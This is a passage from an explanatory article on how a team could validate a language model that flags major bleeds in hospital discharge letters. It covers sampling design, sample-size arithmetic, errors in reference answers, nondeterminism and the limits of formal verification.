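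Rewording a prompt often has little effect on average behaviour. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with checked paraphrases on four models and found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour it studied. Prompts that differ in strategy as well as wording can have much larger effects. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, GPT-4o found 32% of the breathing tubes on chest X-rays with a minimal prompt and 80% with one that asked it to reason step by step. For a type of heart catheter, it did better with the minimal prompt, finding 60% rather than 40%.

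The team can choose its prompt, but it cannot control how doctors write. Alkaeed and colleagues studied something closer to that problem by rewording the medical case itself. They had a language model rewrite each of 200 multiple-choice questions in ten ways, for instance by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. After automated checks and a clinician's review, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained. On average, the 16 models changed their answers on 7% to 17% of the rewordings. At least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, for 15% to 37% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

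These were small models, with at most 8 billion weights, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. Removing the compression reduced one model's share of unstable questions from 20% to 12%. Diagnosing a patient from a description is also harder than noticing that a letter records a transfusion. For these reasons, the rates for a leading model in the letter study could well be much lower. Even so, the team can't assume that the model will treat two letters alike just because they describe the same bleed.

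### Do the engineers' methods carry over?

The National Academies give several reasons why the methods for simulations do not carry over directly to *foundation models*, their term for general-purpose models, and have no equivalent for them. Some of these reasons apply to the letter study. A foundation model is opaque, so people may be unable to trace an error to its training data or to the type of input. This undermines the steps in which engineers split the error by source and compare each part with what they expected.

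The standard ways of quantifying uncertainty also assume one kind of input and a well-defined probability for the data. Developers train foundation models on huge unlabelled collections, and it is often unclear where the data came from or how well it represents a particular kind of case. Differences in hardware or software can change the output for the same input. Because people use one model for many unrelated tasks, it is difficult to reconstruct the basis for any single prediction.

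Much of the chapter, however, concerns models of physical systems such as fusion reactors and power grids. It covers checks of whether a model respects the conservation of energy and whether it still works when engineers divide a structure into differently shaped pieces, neither of which applies to a discharge letter. The chapter also calls for tests of what would happen if an operator intervened, which are necessary for controlling a reactor but not for counting past bleeds.

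The other view is that the team doesn't need an equivalent of the engineers' methods, because it can turn the general-purpose model into an ordinary predictor. The team chooses one version of the model and one prompt, allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and specifies which letters the model will read. The result is a procedure that takes a letter and returns one of two answers. The model's other abilities, such as drafting rental contracts, no longer matter to the assessment.

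*Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* describes such a set-up. The researchers used a dated version of GPT-5.2 with a fixed prompt and a predefined answer format, and chose the setting that minimises random variation. The model and human annotators labelled the same 100 clinical notes using the same definitions.

Once the use is fixed, random sampling can replace the two assumptions that support the engineers' argument. If every letter in the study is equally likely to be in the test sample, the sample's error rate is an estimate of the error rate in the whole study. The estimate may be off by chance, but how far off it is likely to be depends on how many letters the team drew and how it drew them, not on how the model works. If the model missed 10% of bleeds, twice what the team will tolerate, the probability that it would find all of 100 randomly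 chosen bleeds would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The team can use standard formulas to calculate an upper limit on the true miss rate from any number of misses in a sample.

Random sampling works even if the model's answers jump unpredictably from one letter to the next, because the sample would contain those jumps in roughly the same proportion as the full set of letters. The team also doesn't need a complete list of inputs. If doctors in the study use five different layouts, a large enough random sample will include all the common ones, even if nobody thought of layout as a variable. A variable that never comes into play during the study can't cause errors there.

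Because the prompt is now fixed, the team doesn't have to show that other prompts would give the same answers. The letters do vary, but the sample reflects that variation. The experiments on wording still matter because they show how little of the evidence would still apply if someone edited the prompt or switched to another model. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), which tested whether small models were good enough for narrow tasks, warns that a score from a single prompt is fragile when the model is close to the pass mark. Trying a few rewordings would tell the letter team how much room for error it has if the prompt needs to change.

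The question also has to stay the same between testing and use. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a range of models on 21 clinical questions. Average accuracy was 93.7% on the easiest question and 62.8% on the hardest, where individual models scored from 4.7% to 98.7%. A model's good result on a question about bleeds would therefore be weak evidence that it can answer one about strokes accurately.

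The two views conflict less than they seem to. The National Academies are right that nobody can break down a language model's errors as an engineer breaks down those of a simulation, and without such a breakdown there is little basis for predicting its errors in unsampled conditions. The argument from sampling doesn't depend on such predictions. In the same chapter, the National Academies also tie assurance to a declared task and operating conditions, and would confine a model to the conditions for which there is enough evidence. Sampling may be all the team needs for the letter study. The letters already exist, so the team can draw its sample from exactly the set that the model will read, whereas the operator of a fusion reactor can't randomly sample faults that haven't happened yet.

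### What a random sample leaves out

The guarantee covers the model's average performance over the letters in the study, but doesn't limit how badly the model may do on a particular kind of letter. It therefore falls short of what Aldieri and colleagues mean by credibility.

Suppose 1% of the letters come from a ward with its own abbreviations, and the model misses every bleed recorded there. A random sample of 1,000 letters would include about ten from this ward, of which perhaps one would record a bleed. The team would see one extra miss and probably wouldn't investigate it. In the full hundred thousand letters, the model would miss about 100 bleeds from that ward. This would barely change the overall count, since the study contains about 10,000 bleeds, but if someone later used the answers to compare wards, this one would appear to have none. The team could test extra letters from any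 ward it suspected, but the sample gives it little reason to suspect this one.

The guarantee also covers only the population that the team sampled. The model's overall error rate can change at another hospital even if its error rate on each type of letter stays the same. Suppose the model finds 98% of the bleeds that doctors name outright in their letters, and 70% of those that a reader has to infer from a fall in haemoglobin or a transfusion. The table shows how the share of missed bleeds depends on how often doctors name them outright.

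| | Bleeds named outright | Bleeds a reader must infer | Bleeds the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 90% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Second hospital | 60% | 40% | 13.2% |

These figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any model that is less accurate on some kinds of case than others. The model meets the team's limit of 5% at the first hospital, but at the second it misses more than twice as many bleeds as the limit allows. A larger sample from the first hospital would not have revealed this. If the team knew the detection rate for each type of bleed, it could predict the second hospital's miss rate from its mix of bleeds, provided that the detection rates were the same there. Clinicians would have to read some of the second hospital's letters to check this.

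## What can be verified: the model, the software around it, or the answer?

Clinicians' time is expensive, so the team wants to establish as much as it can without them. Verification needs less of their time than validation, because it compares a system with a written specification. The team could try to verify the language model, the software around it, or each answer as it comes out.

### Proofs about a network

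Testing a neural network shows what it does with particular inputs, while *formal verification* mathematically proves something about every input in a stated region. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest for programs that find such proofs. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit and a property. To prove the property, the program must show that every input meeting one condition leads to an output meeting another. For example, it might have to prove that a network gives a photograph the same label even if any or all of the pixels become slightly lighter or darker.

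Many of these programs start from the range of values each pixel may take and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output. This range is usually wider than the true one, but if all of it satisfies the output condition, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise the program can split the region into pieces and check each one, until it finds a proof, finds an input that breaks the property, or runs out of time.

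The calculation becomes harder as networks grow. The largest network in the 2025 contest was an image classifier with 138 million weights. One set of problems covered transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its two networks had about 70,000 weights each, and the people who proposed them had reduced the number of layers because transformers are hard to verify. The contest's sentence classifier had about 4,000 weights. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) reports that large language models commonly have more than 10 billion weights and concludes that methods which work through the weights would not be practical at that size. The 2025 problems give little reason to disagree with that conclusion.

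Even with a much faster method, the team would have trouble writing the specification. To prove that the model answers "yes" to every letter that records a major bleed, the team would need a mathematical definition of such letters. If it had one, it could turn the definition into a program and would not need the language model. The sentence classifier in the contest avoids this difficulty because its input is 30 numbers, and a region of numbers is easy to define. However, that region may not contain all the ways a doctor could phrase the same finding.

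The team could specify a narrower property, for example that changing the patient's name never changes the answer. Proving this would be useful, but it would not show that the answer is correct.

### Tests and records for the software

Much of the software around the model has an exact specification. For example, each answer must be recorded in the right patient's row. The National Academies recommend defining what each component should receive and return, then testing it separately or replacing it while keeping everything else the same.

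Suppose the letters are long, and a search component called a *retriever* passes the model only the passages most likely to mention bleeding. If it leaves out the paragraph about a transfusion, the model's "no" may fit the text it received even though the patient had a bleed. Clinicians could mark the relevant passages in a set of letters, and the team could count how often the retriever returns them without running the language model. If the retriever leaves out the decisive passage for 4% of the bleeds, those omissions take up most of the 5% that the team can accept missing.

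Anyone who wants to repeat the study also needs to know what the team ran. The National Academies ask developers to keep a *reproducibility dossier*, which records the data, code, hardware, software and *seeds* (the starting numbers for random choices). They also propose a *determinism budget*, a stated limit on how much results may differ between machines. A team that rents a model over the internet can fix the prompt, the settings and a dated version of the model, but it usually can't choose the hardware. That may matter, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips could significantly change a model's responses.

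### Why the same request gets different answers

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable *token* (a word or part of a word), so the same request should always produce the same text. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, as Nowrin summarises in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The responses first differed at the 103rd token.

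The differences come from rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited precision, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The total would be the same every time if the order never changed, but a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. The team can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random. The fault isn't specific to one type of chip, according to passages of the study quoted in Willison (2025).

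A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a small Llama model, first one at a time and then under load. The two versions of a response typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch they soon had little in common, because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. A bare "yes" or "no" has few tokens where a mismatch could occur, but a model that writes out its reasoning first may produce hundreds before it answers.

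In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He and colleagues removed the variation by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical. The fix slowed the model down, with one job taking 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on another system, where a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the speed of a batch of 11 by 56%. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recalculates it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token whenever the two results differ.

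*CoRun* (2026) describes another method and tests it on 32 prompts, each run alone and then in a batch of 32. The outputs matched exactly on all three models tested. They were at most 8 tokens long, enough for a "yes" or "no" but too short to reveal a divergence like the one at token 103. Users who want some randomness in word choice also need a fixed seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed repeats the random draws but does not affect the rounding.

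Repeatability helps an inspector rerun the study and lets the team attribute a change in the answers to a change in the prompt. It doesn't make the answers more accurate, since a perfectly repeatable model that misses a bleed in a letter will miss it every time. An error rate estimated from a random sample doesn't depend on repeatability either. If the test letters go through the same service as the letters in actual use, under a similar load, the measured rate already accounts for answers that change between runs.

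### Answers that people can check

Some answers can be checked without any of this information about the model. If a model writes a program, a programmer can run it on cases with known results. If a model reports that a patient's haemoglobin fell from 12.1 to 9.4 grams per decilitre, simple code can check that both numbers appear in the letter and that the fall exceeds the 2 grams per decilitre in the definition of a major bleed.

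The strongest check of this kind is a machine-checked proof, and a result from November 2026 shows how much it can establish. The result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications, and cleverer methods take fewer. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had brought the best known value down to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

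In October, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4 (2.25). Several mathematicians have since re-proved the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

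The manuscript is 111 pages long and depends on several other new papers. But OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. A small program called a *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A separate file contains the statement to be proved. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. It then defines the exponent and states that it equals 9/4. Maier read this file and found it short and clear.

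Nobody had reported an independent check when Maier wrote on 30 November, but Go Check Yourself had done so by 5 December. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the 257,771-line Lean proof and checking it with two kernels written in different programming languages. Both kernels accepted the proof, with no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The auditors didn't need access to OpenAI's model or any view about how it reasons.

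Without such a check, work from the same source can vary widely in quality. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of many of its results, but not all. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) that about 42% of the main results in the collection had one by late November. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the other manuscripts in October because of a sign error. A reader who knew only that the model was good at mathematics could not have told those three from the rest.

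### Does the statement mean what people meant?

Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI proof, about the flow of fluids, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches the question they were asking.

The manuscript's theorem about the exponent allows programs to divide, but the Lean version does not. The difference is small, because the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division leaves the exponent unchanged for infinite number systems. Maier could tell this only by knowing Strassen's result, which the Lean check does not cover. There is also no Lean proof of the manuscript's claim about the minimum number of multiplications and divisions for grids of each size.

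A formal statement can also be true only because nothing fits its definitions. The same work implies that any circuit able to test a list for repeated entries must exceed a certain size. If a mistake in the definitions meant that no circuit could count as such a test, the statement would be true but useless, because it would apply to no circuits. Go Check Yourself ruled this out by constructing a circuit for each list size and proving in Lean that it correctly tests for repeats.

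Tests of a program verify less, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose an AI writes the program that totals the team's answers, and it passes 50 tests in which each patient has one letter. Some patients in the study will have bled, gone home, and bled again, so they will have two letters, and the program might count them once or twice. The team has to decide whether it is counting patients or bleeds before it can write a test for this. A team that never noticed the question would see 50 passes and assume the program was right.

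### A second model as the checker

A nurse could judge whether a quoted sentence describes a bleed. But a model that only just met the team's tolerances would flag 18,500 of 100,000 letters, so the team may prefer to have a second language model do this. People can inspect the rules that a Lean kernel applies, but the second model is as opaque as the first, so the team needs evidence that it judges well.

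In experiments by Subasic and colleagues, models graded texts much less consistently when the researchers reworded the instructions. They were more consistent when judging whether a given passage supported an answer, which is close to the second model's job here. A second model might therefore be good at rejecting quotations about old bleeds.

But the second model's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong. If it mistakes a haemorrhage in 2019 for a new one, it may accept that quotation however the team words the instructions. The team therefore has to measure the model's accuracy against clinicians' verdicts first, even if it is the most capable model available.

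Missed bleeds are harder for a second model to catch, because it may miss the same ones. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and a vague letter is hard for any of them to interpret. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 letters record a bleed, and the first model misses 500 of them. A second model, which on its own would also miss 5% of all bleeds, rereads every letter the first one cleared. The table shows two ways its errors might overlap with the first model's.

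| | Missed bleeds the second model catches | Bleeds both models miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 475 | 25 |
| Errors mostly shared | 100 | 400 |

The team could not distinguish these cases by how often the models agree. The first model clears about 81,500 letters, nearly all of them correctly. The number of those on which the second model agrees would differ by only 375 between the two cases, or less than half a percentage point. Agreement is high mostly because many of the letters are easy.

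To measure how much the errors overlap, clinicians have to find bleeds that the first model missed and count how many the second model catches. A random sample of 1,000 letters would contain about 5 such bleeds, so the team would need about 10,000 letters to collect 50. Choosing a model from another developer may reduce the overlap, but the team can't know by how much without measuring it. A check that works differently, such as a search of the hospital's diagnosis codes, is more likely to fail on different letters, although codes as poor as those at Lausanne would catch very few bleeds.

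### Reported bleeds and missed bleeds

The exponent result combines a claim that some method reaches 9/4 with a claim that no method does better. Producing such a method is enough to establish the first claim, and Shpilka did so. The second requires a proof that covers every possible method.

The model can produce evidence for a reported bleed, as it can for a claim that a method exists. If the team requires a quoted passage with every "yes", a nurse can quickly rule out false alarms by reading a sentence or two instead of several pages, looking further only if it is unclear when the bleed happened.

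Quotations can't reveal a bleed that the model missed, because a "no" is a claim about everything in the letter. Mathematicians can prove claims about every case because they have exact definitions, but nobody has an exact definition of a letter that records no bleed.

The team can recover some of the missed bleeds by searching all the letters for words such as "transfusion" and "haemorrhage", and having a nurse read any letter that contains one but that the model marked "no". This can work regardless of why the model missed the bleed. But the search would miss a letter that mentions only "coffee-ground vomit", unless that phrase was on the list. Clinicians have to read a sample of the remaining letters in full to estimate how many bleeds both the model and the search missed.

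## How is a language model validated for one defined use?

Once clinicians have read a sample of letters, the team can score the model against the clinicians' answers. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), by the FDA scientists Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, compares this approach with two cheaper ones. Benchmarking runs a model on an established set of questions. It is quick and allows comparisons between models, but it may have little to do with clinical work. In model-based evaluation, a second model judges the first model's answers. The second model's mistakes affect the first model's score, so someone has to show first that it reproduces human judgements. Human evaluation is the closest to clinical use, but it is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. For uses where safety is critical, Garcia and colleagues expect model-based methods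 to complement human evaluation rather than replace it.

No established benchmark is likely to contain the letter team's question and its hospitals' letters, and checking a second model also takes clinicians' time. The team must therefore pay clinicians to read letters, but a careful design will get more evidence from each one.

### Fixing the system and drawing the letters

The team first freezes everything that affects the answers, including the dated version of the model, the prompt, the settings, any retriever, the code that turns a response into "yes" or "no", and the instructions for nurses who reread flagged letters. If someone improves the prompt halfway through, the results come from two different systems. In high-consequence settings, the National Academies would require developers to repeat the assessment after any such change.

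The frozen procedure also has to cover cases where the model gives no usable answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems and generally counted a task as unanswered if it ran for more than eight hours. One agent failed a problem because it kept reaching its limit on output length, although it solved the same problem in another run. If the letter team left such cases out of the score, a model could score well by failing to answer the longest and most complicated letters. The team can count each case as an error or send it to a nurse, who then becomes part of the system under test.

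Next, the team defines the population of letters the result should cover, for instance every discharge letter from four named hospitals in 2025 for an adult taking the drug. The team also has to decide whether to include awkward cases, such as scanned letters and letters about patients who died in hospital. Excluding the letters about patients who died would remove the fatal bleeds.

A computer then draws letters at random from this population. The team excludes any letters it used while writing the prompt, because it has already adjusted the system to suit them. The developer should not have trained the model on the test letters either, but the team can seldom check this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed this problem with a testing programme that withholds its data from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program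 to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute their own datasets and have NIST test leading models on them. A hospital might not be allowed to share its patients' letters with NIST, but letters that have never left the hospital are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

Random sampling is a slow way to collect bleeds, since nine letters in ten don't record one. The team may sample some groups of letters more heavily than others, but it has to draw at random from every group and weight the results to match the population. If it looked for bleeds only among the letters that the model flagged, the measured miss rate would be zero by definition. Choosing letters by diagnosis code could also bias the sample, because the bleeds that hospitals code may be the ones that doctors described most plainly. And if clinicians skip every letter that contains no word for bleeding, they will never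 see the model's misses among those letters.

### Reference answers can be wrong

Clinicians read the sampled letters without seeing the model's answers. How often they agree depends on what they are asked. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reviews trials in which a central committee rechecked the treating doctors' judgements. In one trial, the committee and the doctors agreed 88% of the time on whether a patient had a major bleed. In another, they agreed only 54% of the time on whether the treatment had caused an adverse event. The letter team should therefore ask its clinicians whether the letter records a major bleed rather than whether the drug caused it.

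Practicing on shared cases helps reviewers judge consistently. *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* describes how ten members of a trial committee each judged the same ten suspected bleeds from the digestive tract, then met by video to explain their reasoning and agree on how to apply each criterion. In *Validation of electronic health record-based International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis bleeding*, a nurse and a cardiologist both reviewed the first 20 of 433 cases. After their agreement reached 90%, the nurse reviewed the rest alone and took unclear cases to the cardiologist.

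That threshold would be too low for the letter team, because a reader who answered "no" to every letter could reach it. The team should also check agreement on a scale that corrects for chance. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* reports that experts gave the same answer 75% of the time on one set of simple questions about cancer patients, but scored only 0.34 on such a scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was low because most of the answers were negative.

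Even a few mistakes in the reference answers can reverse the result of a study. Suppose 100 of 1,000 letters record a bleed. The clinicians identify all 100 but also wrongly mark nine of the other 900 (1%) as recording one. A model that makes no mistakes will answer "no" for those nine letters. Measured against the clinicians' answers, it will have missed 9 of 109 bleeds, or 8.3%, and will fail the team's 5% limit.

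Clinicians' mistakes can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the clinicians overlook five vaguely described bleeds out of 100, and the model misses the same five and four others. Its true miss rate is 9%, but the measured rate will be 4 out of 95, or 4.2%, and the model will pass.

If two clinicians read each letter independently and a third settles their disagreements, they will correct many careless errors but may still leave some letters undecided. In the myeloma study, the experts agreed directly on 65.2% of 500 items and an adjudicator settled another 28.6%. The researchers excluded the remaining 6.2%, nearly all because both experts had declined to answer. Excluding unclear cases probably makes a test easier than actual use, where the model has to answer every letter. The letter team could instead keep the undecided letters and calculate the score twice, counting them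 first as bleeds and then as non-bleeds. If the model passes only one way, the result depends on letters that the clinicians could not classify.

*TheoPhysEval* shows how a capable model can expose errors in the test used to evaluate it. Physicists supplied the problems and answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and after the physicists corrected these, all the disputed answers were right. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, the researchers also discovered that two problems had not fully specified which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer for those two.

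Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the reference can raise a model's score but never lower it. The risk of an inflated score is small in physics, where a wrong number is unlikely to match a wrong reference. It is much greater for the letters, which have only two possible answers, so the model and the clinicians agree whenever both are wrong. The team should have another clinician reread the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which answer came from the model.

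This establishes only what the letters record, and a letter can be incomplete. *Reliability of major bleeding events in UK routine data* compared routine data with the follow-up of patients in a clinical trial, where a committee reviewed the reported events. The committee identified 559 patients with a major bleed and the routine data identified 599, but only 318 patients appeared in both groups. The letter team could estimate how many bleeds the letters omit by comparing some of the sampled patients' letters with their laboratory results and transfusion records.

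### How many bleeds must the model find?

The team must now decide what result counts as a pass. The highest miss rate it allows is 5%, but a test in which the model misses 3 of 60 bleeds doesn't show that the model meets this limit, because its true miss rate could easily be higher. Suppose the team wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

Consider a model that misses exactly 5% of bleeds. The probability that it finds a randomly chosen bleed is 0.95, and the probability that it finds two is 0.95 × 0.95. For *n* bleeds the probability is 0.95ⁿ. The team needs enough bleeds to make this less than 0.05:

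0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The test needs at least 59 cases. A model that misses 5% of cases would find all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485, and a model with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to do so. If the team's model finds all 59, the team can therefore reject a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliable the test is, since an unacceptable model would pass it less than one time in twenty.

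The team could use a larger sample and allow some misses. To allow one, it adds the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none:

0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ < 0.05

The smallest number of bleeds that works is 93. The same method gives 124 if the team allows two misses and 153 if it allows three. The table also shows how often a good model would pass each test.

| Misses allowed | Letters with a bleed | Random letters, if 10% record a bleed | Chance of passing if the model misses 1% | Chance of passing if the model misses 2% |
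|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | about 590 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | about 930 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | about 1,240 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | about 1,530 | 93% | 63% |

The smallest test is a bad choice unless the model is nearly perfect. A model that misses 2% of bleeds is well within the limit, but it would fail the smallest test 70% of the time. The larger tests would fail good models less often, but they require more reading. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on a letter, 1,530 letters will take about 255 hours of their combined time.

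Older detection methods would be unlikely to pass. Draper and colleagues cite two earlier studies whose methods found 84% and 91% of major bleeds. Even the better method would have less than a 1% chance of finding all 59 bleeds.

The team has to choose a row of the table before it sees any results. If it plans for 59 bleeds but continues to 93 after finding one miss, a model that misses exactly 5% of bleeds has a 7.5% chance of passing, because it can pass at either 59 or 93. Trying several prompts creates a similar problem. If five prompts each miss exactly 5% of bleeds and the team tests each on a new sample of 59, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will pass.

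The numbers of random letters in the table are averages. A sample of 590 letters will contain fewer than 59 bleeds nearly half the time, and the team would need about 720 letters to have a 95% chance of getting enough. Or the team could put the letters in random order and have the clinicians read until they reach the 59th bleed. This is valid because the stopping point depends on how many bleeds they have found, not on how the model did.

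Researchers often have to guess how common the event is when they plan a study. In *Detection of Antithrombotic-Related Bleeding in Older Inpatients*, the team assumed that 7% of hospital stays involved a major bleed and that its algorithm would detect 70% of the bleeds it targeted. Under these and other assumptions, the study needed at least 704 records, and four physicians reviewed 754.

The same sample can also be used to test for false alarms, but it may be more than large enough for one use of the model and barely large enough for another. About 531 of the 590 letters record no bleed. If nurses will reread the flagged letters, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the model can raise up to 41 false alarms and still pass with 95% confidence. If the team will use the raw count, the limit is about 1.1%, and the model can raise only one.

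### From the test letters to all the letters

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of statistical guidance, distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a test. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The letter team wants to know generalised accuracy, which is more uncertain because a different random sample would have contained different letters. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the test can't show which is better in general.

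One common way to calculate the uncertainty is to divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST considers this valid for generalised accuracy, but it fails when a model makes no mistakes. If the model finds all 59 bleeds, the standard deviation is zero, so the formula implies that the miss rate is certain to be zero. The calculation with 0.95ⁿ avoids this error.

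Running the model several times on each letter makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but ten runs on 59 letters are not equivalent to one run on 590, because the repeat runs add no information about letters outside the sample. NIST recommends considering a *generalised linear mixed model*, a statistical method that separates variation between runs on the same question from variation between questions. It also estimates how difficult each question is, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

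NIST applied the method to 22 leading language models, which averaged about 83% on two tasks: reading small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get the same table question right or wrong each time, but their answers to a single argument question varied more. The letter team could look for the same difference in a development sample. If the model misses the same letters on every run, the team should find out what those letters have in common. If the misses vary from run to run, it might help to run the model three times and take the majority answer, as long as the team adopts that rule before it freezes the system.

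### When letters are not independent

Multiplying 0.95 by itself assumes that each bleed is a separate test of the model. This assumption holds if the team draws each letter separately at random from the whole population, even when many letters resemble each other, but not if related letters enter the sample together.

Suppose that, to save time, the team picks 20 wards at random and takes three bleed letters from each. The resulting 60 letters would be more than enough if they were independent. But each ward has its own template, and in the extreme case the model reads either all of a ward's letters correctly or none of them. The second and third letters from a ward then add no information, so the team has in effect tested the model only 20 times. A model that fails on 5% of wards would pass with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, instead of less than 5%.

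Letters from one ward are usually only partly alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of letters by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of letters from each ward and *ρ* is the correlation between the model's errors on them. If *m* is 3 and *ρ* is 0.2, the 60 letters provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. Several letters about one patient cause the same problem, especially when a doctor has copied paragraphs from an earlier letter.

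Likewise, a thousand letters from one hospital are a sample of one hospital if the team wants to draw conclusions about hospitals in general.

### Rare and serious errors

A miss rate of 5% might be acceptable for major bleeds overall, but the team may want a stricter limit for bleeds inside the skull. A test that allows no misses requires roughly 3 divided by the limit in bleeds, so the number rises as the limit falls. The number of randomly chosen letters needed to find them rises even faster if the event is rare. For example, if one major bleed in ten is inside the skull, 1% of the letters might record one.

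| Highest acceptable miss rate | Bleeds needed, with none missed | Random letters, for all major bleeds | Random letters, for bleeds inside the skull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 299,500 |

The study has only 100,000 letters, of which about 1,000 would record a bleed inside the skull. Random sampling therefore can't establish the strictest limit, and even the 1% limit would require clinicians to read nearly a third of all the letters. The team could make the outcome depend less on the model, for example by having a nurse read every letter that mentions a head scan. The team would then only have to show that letters recording a bleed nearly always mention a head scan, which a simple search can help to check.

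### Scoring the answers

The model should be scored on the same unit that the study counts. Gaspar and colleagues reported that their single-purpose model correctly classified 91% of sentences but 88% of whole documents. The letter team needs results for whole letters, or for patients if it counts each patient once. It should report missed bleeds and false alarms separately, as counts with confidence intervals.

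NIST's other guidance supports this kind of reporting. In January 2026, the agency announced a draft on automated tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose objectives, run the test and analyse the results. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and warns that a model with internet access during a test may look up the answers. The draft concerns benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. In August, NIST (2026) introduced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, for adapting an assessment to a particular application and measuring its real-world effects.

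The team should also report results for subgroups, especially rare ones. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2025) trained older and smaller language models to find 14 kinds of adverse event, including falls and bleeding inside the skull, in the records of elderly patients. The F1 score was 0.943 for broad classification of whole documents, but 0.675 when the models had to locate and label individual events. The models had the most difficulty with rare events and complicated details.

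The letter team should choose its subgroups in advance. Obvious choices are hospital, type of bleed, and whether the doctor names the bleed outright or the reader must infer it. To show that the miss rate is below 5% in each of four hospitals, the team would need at least 59 bleeds from each one. With fewer, it can still report what it found, but "100% detected" would be misleading on its own. If the model finds all 12 bleeds from a small hospital, its miss rate there could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

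### Testing the people and the model together

If nurses reread the flagged letters, the final count depends on both the nurses and the model, so testing the model alone could be misleading. A trial led by the University of Oxford shows how misleading such a test can be.

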